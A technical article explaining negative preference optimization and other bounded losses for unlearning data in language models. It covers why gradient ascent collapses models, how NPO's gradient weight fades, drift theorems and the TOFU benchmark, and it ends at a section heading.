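# Negative preference optimization and other bounded losses for training language models on dispreferred answers alone

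## Why does training a model only on bad answers tend to destroy it?

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a method for training a language model to make particular answers less likely. The training data pair prompts only with answers that the model should not give. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Negative Preference Optimization* because the obvious way to use such data, running ordinary training in reverse, makes the model lose its general abilities and print repeated words or blank space within a few hundred updates, and sometimes a few dozen. Two other methods from the same year can also learn from bad answers. Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) adds answers sampled from the model itself, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad.

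A *dispreferred answer* is one that training should make less likely. A *loss* is the number that training reduces, and a *negative-only loss* is one whose only labelled examples are dispreferred answers. A loss is *bounded* if it cannot fall below some fixed value, however unlikely the dispreferred answers become.

### Why anyone has only bad answers

Some such data comes from removal requests. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to have organisations erase personal data about them. The European Data Protection Board pointed out in February 2026 that this right is not absolute, and that organisations have trouble deleting data even from their backups. Deleting data from a trained model is harder still, because the text has left traces across billions of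 parameters and retraining from scratch is very expensive. Researchers call the cheaper alternatives *machine unlearning*. The *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. A removal request identifies the forget set, but doesn't include the answers a model would have given if it had never read the text. Only retraining could determine those answers.

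Safety training provides the other reason to train on bad answers alone. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that harmful answers are cheap to collect through user reports or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), while good answers usually have to come from paid human writers. The preferred answers in existing datasets can also be poor. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found only a marginal difference in harmlessness between the answers people preferred and those they rejected in a preference dataset known as HH. Some of the preferred answers were toxic, so a model that imitates them learns some of the behaviour the training should remove.

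Without good examples, training can at most stop the model from giving the bad answer. Yao and colleagues accept this limit and would settle for a nonsensical string in reply to a harmful prompt. But the model then tends to answer other prompts with nonsense too.

### What one training step does

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

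$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each give an answer probability of about 0.005. Logarithms are easier to handle, and the ordinary prediction loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, often divided by the number of tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of the answer and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

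The gradient of the loss measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, if the model gives the next token of the training text probability $p$, descent pushes that token's logit up with strength $1-p$ and pushes every other token's logit down with strength equal to its own probability. All of these pushes shrink toward zero as $p$ nears 1, so training slows down by itself as it succeeds.

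### Gradient ascent has no such brake

Gradient ascent (GA) takes the same step in the opposite direction, so that the prediction loss on the forget set rises. Zhang and colleagues write it as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has a ceiling at 0 and no floor. The push on the dispreferred token still has strength $1-p$, but $p$ is now heading for 0, so the push gets stronger as the work gets done. At $p=0.99$ its strength is 0.01. At one in a million it is 0.999999.

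Zhang and colleagues make the consequence visible with a linear softmax classifier, a model simple enough to work through by hand. It has one weight vector $\theta_l$ for each label $l$, and the logit of $l$ is the inner product of $\theta_l$ with the input $x$. For an example with label $l$, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to $\theta_l$ is

$$(1-p_l)\,x$$

Once the classifier has stopped predicting $l$, $p_l$ is close to 0 and the gradient is about $x$. Each further step of size $\eta$ subtracts about $\eta x$ from the weight vector, so after $t$ steps the logit has dropped by about $\eta t\lVert x\rVert^2$. With an input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, a thousand steps lower the logit by 100 and divide the probability by at least $e^{100}$, even though a probability of one in a million was already negligible. Zhang and colleagues prove the linear rate for two-label logistic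 regression with nearly perpendicular inputs. That setting is much simpler than a language model, where the layers that produce the dispreferred tokens also produce everything else.

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with several layers. If ascent sends the prediction loss to infinity, the logits must grow without limit. If the signals entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit too. Otherwise, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The growth can spread backwards to earlier layers, and in the paper's experiments it was worst in the feedforward blocks.

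*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can make a token unlikely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. The gradient ascent (GA) loss does not depend on which other tokens gain the lost probability. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the objective does not reward the model for preserving anything it had learned before.

### What the collapse looks like

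Zhang and colleagues called the result *catastrophic collapse*, a rapid loss of general ability that often ends in gibberish. Yao and colleagues had already recorded a clear case when they ran gradient ascent on harmful answers with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches, the loss had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to harmful prompts with whitespace or fragments and did no better on ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "### Answer:" over and over.

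At 200 batches, the loss of 60 meant that the recorded harmful answers had become extremely unlikely, but the model could presumably still produce other harmful wordings. The loss therefore gave no usable signal for when to stop training.

Some evidence suggests that the main problem is knowing when to stop. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single gradient ascent step can unlearn a training example in linear predictors and small two-layer networks, so the direction of the step is not wrong in itself. But stopping at the right time is hard in practice. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report that general ability collapses within tens of steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied from case to case with no pattern they could find.

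Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the forget set and the retain set usually resemble each other statistically, so lowering performance on one also lowers it on the other. In their logistic regression example, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can leave the model further from one retrained without the forget set than it was at the start. If they are right, a loss that slows the ascent on the forget set will slow the damage without removing its cause.

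Adding a *retain loss*, which keeps the model accurate on the retain set or close to its old outputs there, helps but does not solve the problem. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) combined gradient ascent with such a loss in *TOFU* and still saw gibberish after two passes through the forget set. One reply about an invented author's career began sensibly and then turned into "running running running".

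### The preference loss from which NPO derives

A loss with a brake already existed in preference training, where people compare pairs of answers. The older approach first trains a reward model to predict those comparisons. It then trains the language model to earn high reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty for drifting from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

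$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

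Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form, in which each answer's probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the model: $\beta$ times the *log-ratio*

$$R(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

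plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is negative once training has suppressed an answer. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, says that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

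$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta R(y_w)-\beta R(y_l)\big)\right]$$

A gradient step on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ and lowers that of the dispreferred answer $y_l$. The step is scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight $\sigma(\beta R(y_l)-\beta R(y_w))$, where $R$ is the log-ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. Both log-ratios start at 0, so the weight starts at one half. If training cuts the dispreferred answer to a thousandth of its original probability and leaves the preferred one unchanged, the weight falls to about 0.001 with $\beta=1$, but only to about a third with $\beta=0.1$. So $\beta$ controls how soon the weight shrinks the updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

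*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering DPO implicitly, through the reference model. However, the loss contains log-ratios only for the two labelled answers, so no term measures how far the model has moved on any other text.

NPO is DPO without the preferred answer. Duan and colleagues concluded that this loss would still lead to collapse, so D2O also uses other answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it slows the collapse enough to be useful.

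### Three meanings of "bounded"

The bounded losses for dispreferred answers have a lower bound, and their gradients shrink as the answer becomes unlikely. The model's parameters keep moving, though, so "bounded" does not mean that they stay near their starting values.

If a loss has a floor, its push on the answer's log-probability must fade as that log-probability falls. The log-probability can fall forever, so a push that stayed above some fixed strength would eventually carry the loss through any floor. A fading push does not guarantee a floor, however. If $s = -\log p$, the slope of the loss $-\log(1+s)$ shrinks to 0 as $s$ grows, but the loss still falls without limit. Yin and colleagues define a loss as *token-saturating* if its push on a token's logit has an upper bound that goes to 0 with the token's probability. NPO met this definition at every checkpoint they examined, with a bound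 proportional to $p^\beta$.

An earlier loss shows both properties in a simple form. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the likeliest next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 percent in human text. They treated tokens that had already appeared as negative candidates and charged the model, for each one,

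$$-\log(1-p)$$

The loss on a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, which reaches its minimum of 0 when $p=0$. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step for that token multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. This factor, the *gradient weight*, is 99 at $p=0.99$, 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.001$.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes unstable training to the large values near $p=1$, because the same factor multiplies the push on every other token. This concern looks overstated at the logits. The push on another token $j$ is $p_j\,p/(1-p)$. Since the other tokens' probabilities sum to $1-p$, the pushes on them sum to $p$, which never exceeds 1.

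A more practical weakness is that the weight depends only on the current probability of a single token. A harmless "the" in the middle of a harmful sentence is pushed down with nearly full weight if the model gave it a high probability. Welleck and colleagues could tolerate this because they always combined this loss with training on ordinary text, which repairs such damage.

The theorem that gives gradient ascent its linear rate also covers NPO. In the same logistic regression setting, the distance NPO moves the parameters from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the distance under gradient ascent by about ten, while under NPO it adds roughly as much as going from 10 steps to 100 did. Zhang and colleagues think some movement of this kind is probably unavoidable, since unlearning has to undo earlier training. It can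 still damage the model's output. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, print a reply from an NPO-trained model that consists largely of the word "nor".

Garg and colleagues limit how far the parameters themselves can move. They keep the unbounded GA loss but train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that correct the original ones. A sine or hyperbolic tangent function limits the size of every entry in that correction, even if the loss keeps falling.

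### How TOFU measures forgetting and damage

Comparing these losses requires a test with a known standard for successful forgetting. Maini and colleagues built one, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, for a total of 4,000 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from this dataset. The experimenter trains a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent). The standard for success is a second model trained only on the authors to be kept.

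*Model utility* is the score for general ability. It draws on three sets of questions: the retained invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set Maini and colleagues take three measurements:

- the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length on the invented authors by taking $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$ for an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens to question $q$, and computed as a share among multiple-choice options on the other two sets;
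- ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's reply;
- a score based on the *truth ratio*, the average length-adjusted probability of several false answers divided by that of a paraphrased true one.

Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one very low value can sharply reduce it. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

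*Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the model that never saw the forget set. Each model gets a truth ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A low value is evidence that the models differ. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

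That threshold is easier to pass on the smaller tasks. The 1 percent task has only 40 questions, so by the usual large-sample formula, a largest gap of up to about 0.30 still passes. The 10 percent task has 400 questions, which lowers the limit to about 0.10. A pass also means only that the test found no difference in truth ratios, which doesn't show that the two models are alike.

Forget quality is low when a model unlearns too much or too little. A model that has never read about an author still replies in fluent sentences with plausible wrong details, so its truth ratios are distributed differently from those of a model reduced to gibberish. Gradient ascent therefore raises the score at first and then lowers it. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues on the 1 percent task, the score peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply.

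## How does negative preference optimization limit its own push?

The DPO loss compares the log-ratio of a preferred answer with that of a dispreferred one. Zhang and colleagues had only dispreferred answers, so they deleted the preferred answer's term and kept the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta R(y))\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

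The two forms are equal because $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^{t})$, and $e^{\beta R}$ is the probability ratio raised to the power $\beta$.

Deleting the preferred answer's term from the DPO loss is the same as setting it to 0, so NPO treats $y$ as the loser of a comparison with an imaginary answer whose probability never changes. In DPO, subtracting one answer's term from the other's also cancels an unknown constant that depends on the prompt. With only one answer, the constant doesn't cancel, and NPO leaves it out. The model of human choice behind DPO therefore no longer justifies the loss, and the argument for NPO depends on how its gradient behaves.

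The second form shows that the loss cannot fall below 0, because a probability ratio cannot be negative and the logarithm is therefore at least $\log 1 = 0$. The loss starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, when the trained model and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and approaches 0 as the trained model's probability for the answer approaches 0.

### The gradient weight

For a single example, the loss is a function of the log-ratio $R$ alone. Its slope is

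$$\frac{d}{dR}\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta R}\right)=\frac{2e^{\beta R}}{1+e^{\beta R}}=2\sigma(\beta R)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $R$ with respect to the parameters is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,2\sigma(\beta R(y))\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

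Gradient ascent has the same formula without the factor $2\sigma(\beta R)$, which is NPO's gradient weight. The loss has a 2 in front so that this weight equals 1 at $R=0$, making the first NPO step exactly a gradient ascent step. The weight then falls toward 0 as training suppresses the answer. If the answer instead becomes more likely than it was at the start, the weight rises, but never above 2.

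Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, write NPO in an equivalent form. Each step computes the weight for every example, treats it as a constant, and performs gradient ascent with each example's gradient scaled by its weight. For any single example, NPO therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent and changes only the length of the step.

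When the trained model gives the answer a much lower probability than the reference model does, the weight is close to $2(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. Each tenfold drop in the answer's probability then multiplies the weight by $10^{-\beta}$, which is 0.1 for $\beta=1$ but about 0.79 for $\beta=0.1$.

### A worked example, and what beta controls

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, which Zhang and colleagues describe as usually the best choice for DPO. The table shows how the weight on one answer changes as its log-ratio falls, and the last column gives the weight for $\beta=1$ instead.

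| Log-ratio $R$ | Original probability divided by | Loss, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | about 22,000 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −50 | about $5\times10^{21}$ | 0.13 | 0.013 | below $10^{-21}$ |
| −100 | about $3\times10^{43}$ | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | below $10^{-43}$ |

Between the last two rows, the gradient ascent loss would fall by another 50, while the NPO loss can fall by only 0.13 more. With $\beta=1$, the push at $R=-10$ is already as weak as it is at $R=-100$ with $\beta=0.1$, because the weight depends only on $\beta R$.

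One way to interpret $\beta$ is to find where the weight falls to one half. This happens at $\beta R=-\log 3$, when the answer's probability is $3^{-1/\beta}$ of its original value. That is a third for $\beta=1$ and one part in 59,049 for $\beta=0.1$. Modest changes per token can produce a drop as large as the second, because $R$ adds up over the tokens of an answer. A fifty-token answer reaches $R=-10$ once each token has lost about 18 percent of its probability.

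As $\beta$ shrinks, the brake engages later and later, and in the limit it disappears. For a fixed $R$ and a very small $\beta$, $e^{\beta R}$ is about $1+\beta R$, so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta R}\right)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\frac{e^{\beta R}-1}{2}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;R$$

The average of $R$ over the forget set is the gradient ascent loss minus the average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which does not depend on $\theta$. So as $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent, up to a constant, and its gradient weight approaches $2\sigma(0)=1$. The constant $(2/\beta)\log 2$ grows without limit, and so does the gap between the loss's starting value and its lower bound. At $\beta=0.001$, the weight is still 0.95 at $R=-100$. For any positive $\beta$, though, the weight falls toward 0 once $R$ is well below $-1/\beta$.

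Training may end long before this limit has much effect. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, made a small network forget every image of one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while a retain loss protected the other digits. A network retrained without the digit had a prediction loss of about 4.4 on the forgotten images. If $\beta=0.1$, a log-ratio of −4.4 lowers the NPO weight only to 0.78, so NPO behaved like gradient ascent with a retain loss. Its logits on the forgotten images differed from the retrained network's by 0.032 (root mean square), compared with 0.038 for gradient ascent with a retain loss.

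SimNPO, a variant with no reference model, ended much closer to the retrained network, at 0.009. But Zhao and colleagues had run it at $\beta=2.5$, which cut its weights to about 0.0001 and effectively switched off the forgetting term. When they swapped the methods' $\beta$ values, the methods swapped behaviour. Apparent differences between losses of this family can therefore come from the settings of $\beta$.

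### How fast the parameters drift

Zhang and colleagues proved the linear drift of gradient ascent and the logarithmic drift of NPO for logistic regression, where the model gives label 1 to input $x$ with probability $\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$. The forget set has $n$ examples, and plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ runs on either loss. They assume that:

- there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the matrix $XX^\top$ of inner products between the forget inputs is invertible;
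- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with no inner product between two of them larger than a constant divided by $n$;
- the starting parameters have bounded length, and the inputs' lengths lie between two positive constants;
- for NPO, the step size is at most 1.

They measure drift as $D(t)=\lVert X(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert$, where the rows of $X$ are the forget inputs. This is the square root of the summed squared changes in the logits on the forget set. After $t$ steps,

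$$c_1\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;D_{\text{GA}}(t)\;\le\;c_2\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}$$

$$c_3\sqrt n\,\log\left(1+c_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)\;\le\;D_{\text{NPO}}(t)\;\le\;c_3\sqrt n\,\log\left(1+c_5\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

The constants depend on the bounds in the assumptions and, for NPO, on $\beta$, but not on $t$ or $n$. Each result has both a lower and an upper bound, so neither method converges.

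The proof follows each forget example separately, which near-orthogonality makes possible. Let $u$ be the amount by which the logit of the example's label has fallen. One step raises $u$ by about

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,(1-p)\,w$$

where $p$ is the label's current probability and $w$ is the gradient weight. Updates for the other examples also leak into $u$, but the bound on the inner products keeps this leakage to at most half of the example's own push. The factor $1-p$ stays between a positive constant and 1, because $p$ only falls during unlearning.

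Under gradient ascent $w$ is 1, so every step adds roughly the same amount and $u$ grows linearly. Under NPO $w$ shrinks like $e^{-\beta u}$. If $k$ gathers up the constants, the path of $u$ stays close to the solution of a simple differential equation:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=k\,e^{-\beta u},\qquad u(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta k t)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the real, step-by-step path stays between two solutions of this kind with different constants.

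With $k=0.1$, gradient ascent lowers the logit by 10 after 100 steps, 100 after 1,000 and 1,000 after 10,000. After the same numbers of steps, NPO with $\beta=1$ lowers it by 2.4, 4.6 and 6.9, and NPO with $\beta=0.1$ lowers it by 6.9, 24 and 46. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO is therefore not very different from gradient ascent for the first hundred steps or so, but the gap then widens. To lower the logit by 100, gradient ascent needs 1,000 steps and NPO with $\beta=0.1$ needs about 2.2 million.

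### A test against a retrained model

Slower drift is useful only if the model, as it drifts, comes close to the one that retraining would produce. Zhang and colleagues checked this on artificial data, where retraining takes very little compute and the retrained model is therefore available for comparison.

The experiment used 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points drawn from 16-dimensional normal distributions, with a randomly drawn label of 0 or 1 for each point. The labelling rules for the two sets pointed in opposite directions, and forget points were more likely to have label 1. In one version, the two distributions had different centres. In another, they were identical, so it was impossible to tell from an input which set it came from.

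The classifier was a random-feature model. A fixed random matrix turns the 16 inputs into 128 numbers, a ReLU function replaces the negative ones with 0, and training adjusts only the 128 weights that combine them into a logit. Zhang and colleagues trained two models for 20,000 steps each, the first on all the data and the second on the retain points alone. They then ran each unlearning method on the first model for 2,000 steps.

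Two distances measure how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one. The *forget distance* is the average KL divergence between the retrained model's predictions and the unlearned model's on the forget points, and the *retain distance* is the same quantity on the retain points. Perfect unlearning would bring both to 0. With separate clouds, the original model started at a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02, so it was far from the retrained model on the forget points but very close to it on the retain points.

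Within 1,200 steps, every method but one had a forget distance below 0.005. The exception trained on the forget examples with their labels replaced by coin flips. The other methods differed in retain distance. It kept growing under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss. It rose slowly and then levelled off under NPO with a retain loss, and also under DPO with a retain loss and coin-flip labels as the preferred answers. NPO with a retain loss gave the best trade-off between the two distances, and NPO alone beat gradient ascent alone. As Zhang and colleagues lowered $\beta$, NPO's path approached that of gradient ascent, as expected from the limit. When the clouds coincided, NPO with a retain loss again came closest to the retrained model.

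NPO stayed stable in this experiment even though the setup breaks the theorem's assumptions, which makes the result better evidence than an illustration of the theorem would be. There are 200 forget points but only 128 features, so $XX^\top$ cannot be invertible. The features are also far from orthogonal, because they are never negative after the ReLU step.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the step size for each method, so the curves over time do not compare NPO and gradient ascent at equal step sizes. NPO's steps were 10 times as large as gradient ascent's on separate clouds and 500 times as large on coinciding ones. Zhang and colleagues think the step size has less effect on the trade-off between the distances than on these curves.

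They also tuned $\beta$, choosing 1 for separate clouds and 10 for coinciding ones. At $\beta=10$, the weight falls to one half after the label has lost only about 10 percent of its probability. Such a large $\beta$ acts almost as a stopping rule, which works well here because the retrained model presumably still gives many of these labels a fair probability. Someone applying unlearning to a real language model has no retrained copy to compare against when choosing $\beta$.

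### From logistic regression to language models

The theorem requires each forget example's direction in parameter space to be nearly orthogonal to the others. But twenty questions about one author share most of their vocabulary and much of their meaning, so suppressing one answer also affects the others. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for logistic regression without assuming near-orthogonality, but the bound is loose. It limits the drift of gradient ascent to a constant times $t$, and that of NPO to the same amount multiplied by the size of the weights. If even one example's weight stays near 1, the two bounds are nearly equal. Fan and colleagues say that the result does not rank the two methods by speed.

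Each step is the product of the weight and the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$. In logistic regression, that gradient is never longer than the input, so the step must shrink as the weight shrinks toward zero. Deep networks lose this safeguard too, because the gradient can grow during unlearning and may offset the smaller weight.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues proved their theorem for plain gradient descent but trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. They mention that this makes AdamW insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If the weights of all the forget examples shrink together, the division should therefore restore part of the lost step size. The weights keep their full relative effect, which shifts the update from suppressed examples to the others and from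 the forget set to the retain loss.

Measurements on language models nevertheless fit the theory fairly well. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models in four stages, one of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests, and then made them unlearn the refusals for one pass through the data. They did this four times per model, putting the refusal stage in a different position each time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 7.2 to 14.9 under gradient ascent when another stage had followed the refusal training, and by 2.2 to 3.4 under NPO.

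The two methods gave almost the same results on Llama 2 13B, where Yu and colleagues used a smaller learning rate. The falls were 0.475 and 0.469 in one ordering, and 0.621 and 0.616 in another. We would expect this if the log-ratios were still close to 0 and the weights close to 1.

The weight cannot correct for the order of earlier training. In the same experiment, NPO lowered the log-probability on the 8B model by only 0.7 when refusal training had come last, so the same loss on the same data gave falls that differed about fivefold depending on that order. Yu and colleagues prove for gradient ascent in linear regression that two models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially fast during unlearning, so they cannot both stay close to a single retrained model. The proof does not cover NPO, but NPO also uses only forget-set gradients, and its reference model reflects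 only where training ended, not the order of the stages.

A weaker push makes training slower. *UPCORE* (2025) reports that NPO needed far more passes than gradient ascent before the model stopped reproducing the wording of the forget set. It used small adapters on a single layer, which may have slowed NPO further.

The weight also doesn't determine which answers gain the lost probability. Wang and colleagues studied this on the TOFU task with ten authors to forget. Every 10 steps of a 70-step NPO run, they tested whether the next update would make the finished model's own replies to held-out questions more likely. They found that it would throughout training, for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. NPO thus seems to steadily favor particular replies, even though its data contain none to imitate. Some agreement is to be expected because the replies come from the end of the same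 run, and the result doesn't show that those replies are good.

### What the fading push does for retained data

The drift $D(t)$ counts only changes in the logits on the forget set, so the theorem does not directly bound the damage to anything else. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) offers an argument to fill the gap. For a small step of size $\eta$,

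$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

A smaller NPO gradient therefore changes the retain loss less per step than gradient ascent would.

This is true, but it is weaker evidence for NPO than it seems, because a smaller gradient slows the forgetting by the same factor. With a forget set of one example and very small steps, NPO passes through the same models as gradient ascent, only later, so the damage at any given degree of forgetting is identical. NPO can do better in two ways. When there are several examples, it can stop pushing on those it has already suppressed while it works on the rest. If training includes a retain loss, that loss can have more influence as NPO's push fades. On the artificial data, NPO beat gradient ascent without any retain data, so the benefit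 there came from the first way alone.

Fan and colleagues found a similar advantage, and its limit, in image classifiers. They made a network forget one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without using retain data. Averaged over the ten classes, test accuracy was 94.4 percent for the original network, 85.8 percent after NPO and 72.4 percent after gradient ascent. In a run they tracked over time, NPO quickly reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to about 2.4 percent, where it levelled off. Test accuracy kept falling, from 92.0 to 85.9 percent, because the remaining push still did harm after forgetting was practically complete.

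The NPO loss keeps falling until the dispreferred answer has probability 0, which is the wrong target if the goal is to match a model retrained without that answer, since the retrained model may well give it a sizeable probability. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this point about forget sets chosen at random. A model that never trained on such a set should do about as well on it as on any new data. By their bound, the chance that the two scores differ by 10 percentage points or more is below one in a thousand for 400 random examples. They were criticizing gradient ascent, but the objection applies to any loss that is lowest at probability 0. It is weaker when the answer is harmful and nobody wants the model to give it at all.

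Even with a retain loss, NPO generally does not converge to the retrained model. At the retrained model, the gradient of the retain loss is 0 by definition, but the NPO gradient is the gradient ascent step times a positive weight. This is generally not 0, so training moves away from the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues derive where training converges, exactly for gradient ascent with a retain loss in linear regression and approximately for NPO. The remaining gap grows with the gradient weights, which NPO controls, and with two factors it does not control: the retrained model's error on the forget examples and a quantity they call *leverage*, which measures how strongly a change in the output on a forget example carries over to other outputs.

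Zhao and colleagues also tested whether leverage predicts damage in a language model. Before any unlearning, they computed an approximate leverage score for each retained TOFU example on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They then compared the ranking by score with how much unlearning disturbed each example. The rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.49 across the methods they tried, including NPO. These correlations are well above chance, but no better than those from ranking the examples by their ordinary loss or the size of their gradients.

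## What is gained by dropping the reference model or weighting single tokens?

NPO computes its gradient weight from the log-ratio $R$ of the whole answer. Because $R$ adds up over tokens, the weight shrinks sooner on long answers than on short ones. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.5 (to about 61 percent of its original probability). A 10-token answer has $R=-5$ and a weight of $2\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.76$. A 200-token answer has $R=-100$ and a weight of $2\sigma(-10)\approx0.00009$.

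NPO now barely lowers the probability of the long answer any further, yet the model may still recite it. If every token started at a probability of 0.95, each is now at 0.58 and is still the most likely token at its position. A model that always picks the most likely token would therefore output all 200.

### Two faults blamed on the reference model

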